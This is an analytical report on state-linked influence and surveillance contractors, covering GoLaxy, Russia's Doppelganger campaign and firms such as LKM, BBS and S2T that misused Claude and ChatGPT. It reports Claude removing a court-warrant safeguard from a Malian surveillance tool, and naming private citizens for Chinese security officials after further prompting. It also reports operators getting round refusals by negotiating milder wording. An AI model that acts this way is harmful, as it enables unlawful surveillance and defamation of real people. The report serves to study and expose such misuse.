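GoLaxy called the Times's information "misinformation". It denied building a bot network or doing any work on Hong Kong or elections, said its products relied mainly on open data, and described itself as a "purely independent commercial enterprise". The Chinese embassy in Washington responded with a general statement about China's rules for AI. After the Times contacted it, GoLaxy began removing references to its government work from its website.

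GoLaxy's claim of independence is hard to reconcile with its ownership and customers. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) found from company records that government bodies own almost a third of the firm. Its largest shareholder is Sugon, a state-backed supercomputer maker, and its customers include party internet offices in Tibet and Qinghai. More direct evidence comes from one of the GoPro scripts, in which the speaker introduces the system on behalf of a laboratory at the academy's Institute of Computing Technology, which had made smart propaganda one of its eight priorities. GoLaxy's denial about bots is also hard to reconcile with scripts that give the number of bots, though the company may have exaggerated in them.

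### Selling the tools for use abroad

Ohlberg gives two reasons why tools for managing opinion at home come to be used on foreign platforms. First, Chinese citizens and emigrants use these platforms, so an incident that embarrasses a city government can start on X. Even small cities with few foreign connections now want suppliers that cover Western social media and can control thousands of fake accounts there. Second, Beijing sees these platforms as a place to compete with the West, and military and state security units want tools to do so. Some of the demand is more ordinary. One form in the GoLaxy files is a request for news of coups, unrest and crime in Pakistan, Iraq, Nigeria and other countries where Chinese companies have projects.

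GoLaxy planned this move. A paper in its files argues that older systems served public order in a friendly domestic environment, and that the new one had to work worldwide against opponents. It cites Western precedents, crediting Cambridge Analytica with an important role in Brexit and in Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004. Britain's data regulator found no good evidence of such a role in Brexit, and the Orange Revolution took place years before the Cambridge Analytica brand existed. Another paper puts American military spending on opinion warfare projects in recent years at tens of billions of dollars and names Operation Earnest Voice among them, but the known contract for Central Command's persona software was worth $2.76 million. A Chinese laboratory was using Cambridge Analytica's boasts to argue for funding, so a contractor's exaggerations can spread by imitation as easily as its methods.

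In China, censors can delete a critical post while commentators flood the discussion around it, and the platforms cooperate. Foreign platforms, which GoLaxy called "uncontrolled" environments, look for coordinated accounts and remove them. This pushed GoLaxy away from bulk posting and toward accounts that each keep to one device, a steady internet address and a single time zone. The U.S. Air Force had asked for something similar in 2010. These accounts are harder to catch, but each one takes more work, and Ohlberg found that GoLaxy was short of money and had trouble creating personas on Facebook.

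Language is the other obstacle. Millions of volunteers can write comments in Chinese, but few can pass for a voter in Ohio. Language models reduce this problem, and Anthropic has found other Chinese contractors using Claude. The models help less with reaching an audience, because a fluent post from a new account with no followers still reaches almost nobody. Reach hardly matters for some purposes, though. Ohlberg points out that crude networks can silence critics by reporting their accounts in bulk or by filling a discussion with junk at a sensitive moment.

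Surveillance equipment is easier to export than online personas. A government can install the equipment on its own country's networks, where conditions are much as they were in China, while personas have to operate on platforms whose owners want to remove them. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, analyzed another leak, from Geedge Networks, which sells a commercial version of the "Great Firewall" that China uses to block and monitor internet traffic. Geedge has exported its systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

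Geedge's researchers were also studying how language models could combine a person's location, contacts and browsing history to predict who might become "harmful". In 2024 they complained of a shortage of advanced chips and turned to older methods that need less computing power. Benson and Goldstein attribute the delay to American export controls. The timing fits that explanation, although demand for chips was also surging inside China. How well the predictions worked is unknown, and the files do not show that Beijing has access to the data that Geedge's foreign customers collect.

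## Russia's Social Design Agency and the problem of inflated results

GoLaxy wrote its scripts to win funding, and outsiders have little to check them against. They can examine the Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations firm, much more closely. Since 2022 the firm has run a campaign, which researchers call Doppelganger, that spreads fake articles on copies of real news sites. In September 2024 American prosecutors released some of the firm's internal documents, and German and Estonian journalists began reporting on a much larger leak of its files.

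### The firm and the Kremlin

The prosecutors' documents accompany the U.S. Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), in which an FBI agent asked a court to let the government seize 32 internet domains. According to the agent, Ilya Gambashidze founded both the Social Design Agency, which specializes in election campaigns, and Structura, a technology company next door. Both firms list Russia's lower house of parliament and its Interior Ministry as clients. The agent wrote that the two firms and ANO Dialog, an organization that ran a related set of invented news brands, worked under the direction of Sergei Kiriyenko, President Putin's first deputy chief of staff.

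The best evidence of Kiriyenko's role is Gambashidze's notes, which cover at least 20 meetings at the presidential administration between April 2022 and April 2023. At the first meeting described, seven weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Kiriyenko told the group to use exaggeration and to create a "nuclear psychosis" about a coming war. In July he called the job "an impossible task". The group had earlier persuaded him to target five countries, but it now decided to concentrate on Germany because "the Germans are more dependent than the French", presumably on Russian energy.

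Kiriyenko's office also read samples of the work. A note from August 2022 records that the office had liked three articles. By January 2023 Gambashidze wrote that the officials expected "fake news from us every day". He also wrote that someone had reported on the project to the president, whom the FBI agent took to be Putin. Reading the articles let the officials judge whether they suited their purposes, but did not show them whether any Germans had read them.

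### How a fake article reaches a reader

The firm's manual for a campaign in Ukraine divides the work into monitoring, analysis, production and delivery. About a fifth of the firm's staff of just over 100 looked for divisive issues in foreign news and social media. Writers then produced an article of 2,000 to 5,000 characters, ten comments and three teasers to promote it. Outside translators put the articles into other languages. The FBI matched file names on the translators' invoices to headlines on a fake Washington Post site.

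To make such a site, the operators leased an address that differed from the newspaper's real one only in its ending. They copied the layout and logo, and put a real reporter's name and photograph above the false article. The other links on the page led to the genuine newspaper. Anyone who typed in the bare address got a blank or error page, because only the full link to a particular article worked. Search engines generally did not list these sites, which helped hide them but also made people unlikely to come across an article by accident.

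The operators therefore had to bring readers in. They posed as citizens of the target country on fake profiles and posted comments with links. They also bought Facebook advertisements under names such as "CNN California", and some of the advertisements used images apparently made by AI. France's agency for detecting foreign digital interference, VIGINUM, counted more than 600 advertisements on over 160 Facebook pages in the first half of 2023. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) describes how the firm exploited weaknesses in the advertising system of Facebook's owner, Meta.

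A link in one of these posts reaches the fake article through a series of redirects. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), by Alethea, an American company that tracks online deception, describes the redirects used in a recent wave. The link opens a throwaway domain, which leads through a cloaking page and a redirect server to the cloned site. A cloaking page typically shows something harmless to a platform's checkers and passes other visitors on. If the platform blocks one link, the operators can replace it and keep the same cloned site. In this wave, 16 throwaway domains led to three cloned sites.

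ANO Dialog created sites under invented brands that did not imitate existing ones. DFRLab's *Doppelganger* (2024), by researchers at the Atlantic Council, found sites aimed at LGBTQ+ Americans, Texas farm workers and Jewish Americans. Some articles appeared on both the invented and the cloned sites, which the FBI agent took as evidence that the organizations were working together.

### What the firm counted

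One undated plan sets targets for commenting on social media in France and Germany. The firm called them "key performance indicators", but they measure only its own output. The plan also warns that using comments to post large numbers of links to the project's own sites was "ineffective", because social networks treated the links as spam, deleted the comments and blocked the sites. The firm was pitching a different kind of comment campaign, so it had some reason to find fault with this one. Even so, the warning is more believable than the firm's boasts, because the cloned sites depended on this method.

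Outside researchers have also found it easier to count posts than readers:

| Who counted | When | What | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Design Agency | Undated plan | Target for comments in France and Germany | 60,000 a month |
| Social Design Agency | By August 2024 | Press reports about its work | 163 |
| German Foreign Office | December 20, 2023 to January 20, 2024 | German-language tweets from over 50,000 fake accounts | More than 1 million |
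| Alethea | October 7 to 9, 2026 | Posts on X promoting about 50 fake personas | About 150,000 |

The German Foreign Office's total is more than 30 times the monthly target for comments in Germany, so software must have done much of the posting. But the leaked comment logs contain mistakes and uneven delays typical of people working by hand. The firm, or others working with it, probably used slow human commenting and fast automated posting at the same time.

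None of these figures measures the size of the audience. Alethea looked for an audience and found that individual posts drew "little authentic engagement", meaning few reactions from real people. By October 10 only about 38,000 of the 150,000 posts were still visible, because X had suspended many of the accounts.

### Exposure as a selling point

Thomas Rid, who studies the history of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, examined the larger leak and discussed it in the podcast *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). An anonymous source had given about 3,000 files to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and the Baltic news site Delfi in August 2024. Rid suspected that an American intelligence agency was behind the leak, partly because someone seemed to have removed information about American targets, but he stressed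 that this was speculation.

Rid found that the Social Design Agency's reports for the Kremlin were full of foreign press coverage, translated into Russian and shown with the newspapers' logos. In some, the firm boasted about the campaign's exposure before giving any figures on the work itself. The first sentence of a promotional video for the presidential administration mentioned Doppelganger, the name outsiders had given the campaign. Rid concluded that the firm's most important audience was its client, and that the West's "anxious coverage" had given the campaign its biggest boost.

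One of the FBI's exhibits, a report by the firm on foreign countermeasures, supports him. It opens by claiming that Western countries are "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". Fifteen quotations follow, some of them padding. Two come from the same Meta report of August 2023. At least two others, including Microsoft's account of celebrities tricked into recording videos, describe "Russia-aligned" actors without naming the firm or Doppelganger. None includes a readership figure.

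Rid thought that too little exposure and too much both help the operators, and he preferred exposure that takes away their servers and accounts. He also conceded that the firm was effective, in large part because the West feared it. If the Kremlin partly wanted to alarm foreign governments, the press folder recorded a real result, though not the one the articles were meant to achieve.

### Effects that clicks do not record

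A story can have influence without many clicks if a prominent person repeats it. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for the exiled Russian news site The Insider based on hacked correspondence, gives an example. In late 2023 a Russian newspaper published a false story about a yacht belonging to President Zelensky. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene shared it, and soon afterward Senator JD Vance asked on a podcast whether Americans should lose benefits so that a Ukrainian minister "can buy a bigger yacht". This would put the story in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, far above the firm's fake accounts.

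The firm put coverage of the yacht story in its folder for the Kremlin, but that does not prove it was responsible for the story. The English version appeared on DC Weekly, a fake news site founded by a former US Marine who lives in Russia, not on a cloned newspaper. It may have come from another part of the Kremlin's network. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, gnidaproject finds signs in files leaked in 2026 that the presidential administration was also coordinating Storm-1516, a separate Russian operation known for planting invented scandals. Rid decided he couldn't accept the firm's claims of credit even as evidence that it had done the work. Vance already opposed aid to Ukraine, so the story only gave him an example to support his view.

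Some effects occur offline. In autumn 2023, people whom Lyndell describes as Russian agents painted Stars of David on buildings in Paris, and the firm's bots spread the photographs. The graffiti could frighten Jewish residents who never saw the posts. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence*, a British study of the difficulty of measuring such operations, describes Doppelganger as trying to smear well-known people. An average engagement figure would miss that kind of harm too.

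Exposing these campaigns also takes resources from researchers and platforms. EU DisinfoLab (2024), a nonprofit that helped expose the Doppelganger campaign, wrote that each exposure used up scarce staff time and legal budgets, while the operators seemed well funded. Doppelganger may not be a fair test of the firm. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) uses the leaked files to assess the whole firm's capabilities.

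These objections show that low engagement doesn't rule out an effect, but they include no measurement that would justify the firm's claims. Even Lyndell, who documents the yacht story in detail, judges that the team has had more failures than successes.

### What the client could not check

The buyer of an exploit can test it, as the Russian broker Operation Zero did before paying Peter Williams, but a government that pays for influence has no such test because many things change public opinion at once.

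The Social Design Agency displayed opinion trends on dashboards and used them to measure its success. If Germans turned against aid to Ukraine because of their heating bills, the dashboard would still show a success for the firm. A better test would compare people who had seen the articles with similar people who hadn't, but a contractor has little reason to pay for a test that might show it had no effect. SCL's claims about the 2014 American elections had the same weakness. The officials may not have pressed for proof either, since they had to report to Putin and a successful project reflected well on them.

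Leaked files are still useful, but some are better evidence than others. Meeting notes and invoices are good evidence of who ordered the work and who did it, because nobody wrote them to impress a client. Proposals are evidence of what a firm hoped to sell. One aimed at the United States promised 200 Twitter accounts, half of them dormant at first, with a million followers in total within a year, or an average of 5,000 each. The affidavit does not say that the firm ever built the network. Reports of results to paying clients are the weakest evidence, and an intelligence service that steals them may be as misled as the client was. Rid added that people in Washington and Brussels can also make money by exaggerating the effects of disinformation.

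### Sanctions, seizures and a return

The European Union imposed sanctions on seven people and five organizations in July 2023, and the United States imposed its own on Gambashidze, Structura's head Nikolai Tupikin and their two firms in March 2024. The American sanctions barred Americans from doing business with the two men and their firms, so prosecutors could treat payments made on their behalf to American domain companies as money laundering. This helped prosecutors go after the websites, and in September 2024 the U.S. Justice Department announced that it was seizing the 32 domains.

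The domains were easy to replace. A week after VIGINUM exposed the campaign's main invented news site in July 2023, an operator leased it a new address for $42.90. At that price, 32 new addresses would cost less than $1,400. EU DisinfoLab had already written in May 2024 that defenders had been able to "wound but not kill" the operation. In July 2024 ANO Dialog apparently lost control of the news site's original address. Its new holders, who are unknown, renamed the site "Rotten Reliable News" and published details of the campaign's methods there.

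The campaign was still active in October 2026, shortly before the American midterms and an Israeli election, when Alethea found it using web addresses that imitated two French news outlets and Israel's Walla! News. Someone had registered the addresses within 90 minutes of each other in May 2025, then left them unused for 17 months. Personas posing as Israelis claimed that Democrats had turned against Israel, while others attacked President Macron in French. More than 1,000 other accounts reposted this material as replies under popular posts, without adding any text that a keyword search could find. Alethea attributed the network to Doppelganger with high confidence because the methods and imitated outlets matched earlier waves, though it noted that parts of the method are sold commercially.

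The firm has also been planning to reach people outside social media. Bloomberg reported in June 2026, in a story republished by Jewish World Review, that 73 newly leaked files described a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks meant to shape what people and AI chatbots say about politics. The Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026* translates a planning file on Europe and Armenia from the same firm. *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026) reports that Kremlin operatives had already used fake media and invented experts in Israel.

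Google had indexed the fake articles that Alethea found in October, whereas search engines had generally missed the earlier cloned sites. Alethea warned that chatbots, especially Grok, might cite the articles in answers about the elections. People could then see a false story without clicking a link, which would be another result that neither the Social Design Agency nor the Kremlin could easily measure.

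## Influence and surveillance firms that use commercial AI models, 2024 to 2026

The Social Design Agency employed just over 100 people and paid outside translators to keep its campaigns going. A firm starting today can do much of that work with a commercial AI model. Since 2024 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic have described dozens of cases in which customers used their models for covert political campaigns or surveillance. Some of these customers were firms that sell to governments and politicians. Both developers have usage policies and close the accounts of customers they catch breaking them.

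### STOIC and the service that ran 100 accounts

In May 2024 OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to five covert influence operations in three months (Michigan Public, 2024). Four came from Russia, China and Iran, and STOIC, an Israeli company, ran the fifth. According to GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, STOIC produced pro-Israel articles and comments about the war in Gaza. It also posted comments on India's elections that attacked the ruling BJP and praised the opposition Congress party.

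The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had hired STOIC and set aside about $2 million for a campaign to win American lawmakers' support for the war. The ministry denied any involvement. No client is publicly known for the Indian comments. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) noted that none of the five operations scored above Category Two on the Breakout Scale, and that they used AI mainly to write text.

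Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an "influence-as-a-service" business that sold influence operations to paying clients and used Claude to decide what its fake accounts did, as well as to write comments. The operator ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook and gave each persona its own political leanings. When a real user posted something, Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore it, based on the client's aims. Claude then wrote any comment in the appropriate language. It also wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the results. The system was similar to the "agentic" one that US Special Operations Command later said it hoped to buy.

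The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, perhaps a few hundred each. None of their posts went viral, but the operator wanted long-term contact and mostly promoted moderate views. The number of interactions is a poor measure of influence, because it can include people who never noticed a like from a stranger. The clients were in several countries outside the United States. Anthropic thought their messages resembled those of state campaigns, but could not confirm a link to any government.

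### LKM Company

Anthropic connected roughly 70 fake news sites with the conflict between Congo and Rwanda and traced the operation behind them to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. LKM seems to have sold political coverage that looked like local journalism. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real news stories. Each had to follow a fixed format, with an exact length and three or four links to other articles on the same site, so that LKM's software could publish it automatically. The links were meant to improve the site's search ranking.

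Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, an average of about 127 per site. LKM sometimes had Claude rewrite one story with opposite political slants for different audiences, or add politics to a story that had none. The articles carried the names of invented reporters. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated faces, commented on the articles and spread them.

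Automation saved LKM work but made the network easier to detect. On September 11, 2025, several sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. LKM also registered the domains over ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted all the sites together, which let Anthropic connect them to a single account.

Anthropic describes a heavy focus on Congo, with 318 articles that mostly took the Congolese government's side. Those are less than 4% of the network's articles, so a client interested in Congo would explain only a small part of the output. LKM may have had other political clients, since the network also covered the United States, Brazil and France. It may also have used many of the articles as filler to make the sites look like working newsrooms. Anthropic reported no refusals by Claude. It rated the network Category Two because the articles drew little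 visible response beyond LKM's own accounts.

### BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, made the Malaysian platform that ran about a thousand X accounts. BBS presented it as a tool for fighting disinformation, but in its own documents the company advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

BBS used Claude to write most of the software. One part combined census data, election data and millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, with an emphasis on race, religion and the monarchy, Malaysia's most sensitive subjects. SCL had needed a psychologist, a paid survey and a team of analysts to score American voters. BBS's thousand accounts would average only four or five per constituency, too few to argue with many voters, so they were probably more useful for making politicians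 look popular. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Anthropic does not say who made it or whether the prime minister knew about it.

BBS also ran a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, whose address it registered on May 10, 2026. Claude rewrote real Malaysian news several times for the site, which then published it under invented bylines. Malaysia Pulse also carried articles from Russian and Chinese state media without naming the source.

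Claude resisted most over BBS's "intelligence dossiers", which made false accusations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. Claude looked into the accusations and found nothing to support them. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation and refused several requests in whole or in part. The operator then negotiated milder wording and continued building.

BBS sold access to the platform, but Anthropic did not identify a paying customer. BBS had pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, which polices online content, but Anthropic found no evidence that it won one. On its dashboards, BBS claimed that the fake accounts had generated millions of views for one senior official. As with the Social Design Agency's reports, the figure came only from the seller, and Anthropic could not verify it.

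### S2T's profiling platform

S2T Unlocking Cyberspace appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells intelligence tools. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that S2T, or someone working on its behalf, was using to build a system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time. Claude identified each author's location and political leanings, assigned the author to one of six groups (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), and gave a confidence rating for each finding. The system also produced briefings in formal Arabic, styled like government documents, that recommended counterarguments for officials to use. Anthropic inferred that the customers were probably in the Gulf, but did not name any.

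Claude also wrote posts for invented people on both sides of Iranian politics. Anthropic counted more than 255 synthetic accounts and suspected that S2T was stockpiling them for later use. That would fit a leaked S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories described in 2023. The brochure offered fake accounts that could join private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, collect members' names and then try to hack their devices.

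The invented posts may instead have been practice material for the software that sorted real ones. Anthropic labels the account names it published as part of a "synthetic training corpus" and does not believe anyone had used them in an operation. It caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that S2T had used the later steps in the brochure against real targets. Anthropic reported no refusals in this case either.

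### One consultant and Mali's phone network

In the most consequential of the September cases, one consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three national mobile operators, which have a total of about 25 million SIM cards. It can recognize a voice after the speaker changes SIM cards, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric registry. It also flags people who use encryption.

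Claude designed and wrote the software but did not analyze anyone's calls. A different AI model, running on the customer's own computers, writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of this information. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the program that writes the dossiers.

Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban did not affect the finished system. Anthropic did not say whom the intelligence service has monitored with the system. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security forces detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and activists, so the potential for harm is clear.

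Geedge's foreign customers had to import surveillance equipment from a company with its own researchers, while the Malian service apparently got most of its software from one person with an AI subscription. That person still needed access to the operators' networks, which only the state could provide.

### What Claude refused

Anthropic reports refusals for only one of these four suppliers, BBS. It may have left others out, but its remaining cases also suggest that refusals were limited. Claude refused explicit requests from two Iranian surveillance units for propaganda and profiles of individuals. It did not refuse many of their requests for surveillance software, including a Firefox extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected the identities of social media users.

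One reason for the difference is that a false accusation can be recognized from the text itself, whereas code that searches phone records looks much the same whether a telephone company or a secret police force asked for it. This excuse is weaker in the Malian case, because the consultant was working for an intelligence service and asked Claude to remove a legal safeguard.

Refusals to write text did not always hold either. Claude declined to write a weekly report for Chinese security officials on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it gave them guidance that named ten private citizens to bring under "control". Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards had not performed uniformly. In the Central African Republic, Claude refused to name real people as militants, a label that could have prompted security forces to act against them. The Russian-speaking operator then switched to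 claims from anonymous sources.

A refusal therefore often made a campaign less extreme without ending it. Closing the account was more effective, at least until the customer opened another. A man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news rotated among 29 Claude accounts, and OpenAI caught the operators of a Russian campaign again a year after first exposing them. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) says the Russian campaign looked like the work of a marketing company.

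### The operations that found an audience

Anthropic and OpenAI both use the Breakout Scale to rate the operations they disrupt. Their ratings for 2026 vary widely:

| Operation | Who ran it | How it tried to reach people | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | One person, who also promoted retail brands | Batches of 50 posts for X | One |
| LKM's news sites | French advertising agency | Its own sites and X accounts | Two |
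| BBS's Malaysian platform | Istanbul technology company | Its own accounts and news site | Two |
| International Burke Institute | Operators in Russia | A fake think tank, social media and Telegram | Low end of Three |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | FM radio and local news outlets | Four |
| "Bogus Bylines", comments | Operators in Iran, possibly a firm for hire | Comments on social media | Two |
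| "Bogus Bylines", articles | The same operators | Articles in existing publications | Four |
| "Dark Clark" | Operators in Russia | Planted stories, forged documents and a research center | Five |

The OpenAI ratings in the last three rows come from *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which the company published on October 8, 2026. Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that reached Category Five.

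The people behind Dark Clark wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They claimed that in May 2026 they had written to schools in Lima, Peru, from a fake education department address, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. That reaction may explain the high rating, since Category Five requires a prominent person to spread the story.

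The same group controlled a "Social Research Center", which published on relations between India and Latin America. A persona called Mia Clark hired and paid its researchers. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the researchers apparently worked in good faith and did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI counted more than 60 articles published by the center, many of them original research.

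The Dark Clark group used ChatGPT for surprisingly little of its influence work. It used the model to translate and edit, and to produce some forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, but mostly to write reports to a superior. In those reports the group took credit for events it had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warned against taking its claims at face value. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) gives the example of a false story that President Javier Milei of Argentina had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Others had already linked that story to Politology, a Russian influence network that reportedly now answers to Russia's foreign intelligence service. OpenAI could not tell whether the Dark Clark group was boasting or was part of Politology.

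Bogus Bylines offers the best available comparison between placing articles in news outlets and commenting on social media, because the same group did both. The group invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with nearly two million Facebook followers, published or republished almost 100 of the articles. The group's social media comments, also written with ChatGPT, attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI thought the activity was consistent with a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, but could not identify the firm.

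OpenAI says the same pattern holds across the 30 operations it has exposed, with those that got into real media outlets tending to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. The ratings exaggerate this difference a little. The Breakout Scale gives Category Four to anything that mainstream media amplify, so a planted article scores higher than a comment even if few people read it. The two million followers are the outlet's potential audience, and nobody has published readership figures for any of the articles. The evidence that the comments drew little response does not depend on the scale.

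Anthropic similarly found, in different cases, that the content it identified reached the most real people through state media, including radio and television. In the Central African Republic, an operator used Claude to help write scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner mercenary group had set up in 2017 and that already had listeners.

Campaigns that claim ties to respected people and institutions do not always work as well as those that use someone else's existing audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be based in Israel and listed famous academics as its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from other people's work. Most of the social media posts promoting the institute got few views, although related Telegram channels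 had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The institute disputed press coverage of the findings, but the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted that the institute had not addressed UNICEF's denial of a partnership with it.

### Does cheaper production mean more influence?

Renée DiResta, a researcher who studies online manipulation, published *Production, Persuasion, and Power* three days before OpenAI published its October findings. DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but finds it an open question whether those campaigns change public opinion.

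The cases support her doubts about quantity. LKM had thousands of articles in 20 languages but almost no visible audience, while Dark Clark did better with about 60 articles and a few planted stories. The AI-written propaganda in the 2024 *PNAS Nexus* study was persuasive, but the researchers showed it directly to participants, an advantage LKM's articles lacked.

Quality may matter more. Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the Iranian articles sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. An editor who would have rejected clumsy English may accept a fluent article, which then reaches the outlet's readers. This most helps people who can already argue a case but write poorly in the target language.

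Reach is a poor measure of the April 2025 service's effect, because its personas tried to build long-term relationships with real users. Nobody has surveyed those users. OpenAI concluded that its two October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI had made some of the work easier.

A government that can read more posts or search more phone records learns more about its citizens, so surveillance, unlike influence, does not depend on persuading anyone. Anthropic describes a Chinese unit that collected intelligence on religious groups. The unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Another operation, probably run by a contractor with Chinese government clients, used Claude to turn 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings that scored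 each item for political sensitivity. Making such reports easier to produce leads almost directly to more surveillance, though the reports may not be accurate.

### What the developers can see

Nearly everything known about these firms' use of AI comes from the companies that sold it to them. Anthropic can see a customer plan a campaign and write its material, but it can't directly see the campaign once it goes live, so it then depends on public posts, other companies and outside researchers. Social media platforms mostly see the finished posts. Anthropic stopped LKM and several other operations before they could build an audience, so their low ratings are weaker evidence that the methods fail than they appear.

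Operators also spread their work across several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that they may use different models at different stages, and the Stop News group made its videos with other companies' tools. OpenAI saw Dark Clark use ChatGPT mostly for paperwork, but the group could have written propaganda with a model that OpenAI does not control. In July 2026 the research group All Eyes on Wagner reported invoices showing that Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, but it did not establish whether those accounts were connected to Dark Clark. OpenAI and Anthropic share some leads, and Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI.

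The developers also have their own interests, and they choose which cases to release. Publishing a case shows that a company monitors its customers, but it can also embarrass the company by showing that its model was misused. One of the June 2026 campaigns that OpenAI exposed spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised, so OpenAI was investigating an attack on itself. OpenAI rated that activity Category One and found no sign that it had spread beyond X. *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues* (Viviani, 2026) reports that OpenAI also accused a Chinese technology company of using ChatGPT to manipulate American opinion.

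Outsiders have been able to check parts of some cases. Forbidden Stories had described S2T's products three years before Anthropic banned the account, and All Eyes on Wagner supplied the tip that led Anthropic to the radio operation. NPR named two outlets, not identified by OpenAI, that had carried the Iranian articles. One of them, Daily Kos, said its staff do not review community posts before publication. The evidence against LKM and BBS is thinner. Anthropic published lists of web addresses and accounts that others can examine, but the link to each company rests largely on Anthropic's own investigation, and its case studies include no reply from either firm.

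## AI developers as suppliers to the Pentagon: contracts, limits and the 2026 dispute

Anthropic could ban LKM and BBS because it could see what they were asking Claude to do. It cannot see what the American military asks, because the military uses a separate version of Claude on systems that Anthropic cannot enter. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on military use, and the company refused. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labeled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Two federal courts have ruled on the label under different laws and reached conflicting conclusions.

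### What the Pentagon bought

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI developers to help it use their models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which Elon Musk founded to build the Grok chatbot. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies would develop "agentic" systems for national security missions, which the Pentagon did not specify. xAI immediately announced a "Grok for Government" product line, shortly after Grok had produced antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler".

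The ceiling on one of these contracts is more than 70 times the cost of Central Command's persona software, which had one obvious purpose. A general-purpose model can summarize reports, write code or draft propaganda. Its use depends on the customer's instructions and any rules in the contract.

Anthropic had the longest public record of classified work among the four, because its lawsuits put the details into evidence. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set them out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three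 branches of the federal government.

### Selling through other firms

Claude Gov reached the military mainly through partners' platforms. Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business had announced in November 2024 that they would jointly offer Claude to defense and intelligence agencies. Other defense contractors built Claude into their products or used it to write the code for them.

When the Pentagon gets Claude through a partner company, the partner agrees to Anthropic's usage policy, so the partner is the company Anthropic can hold to it. Anthropic has to ask if it wants to know how the military is using Claude.

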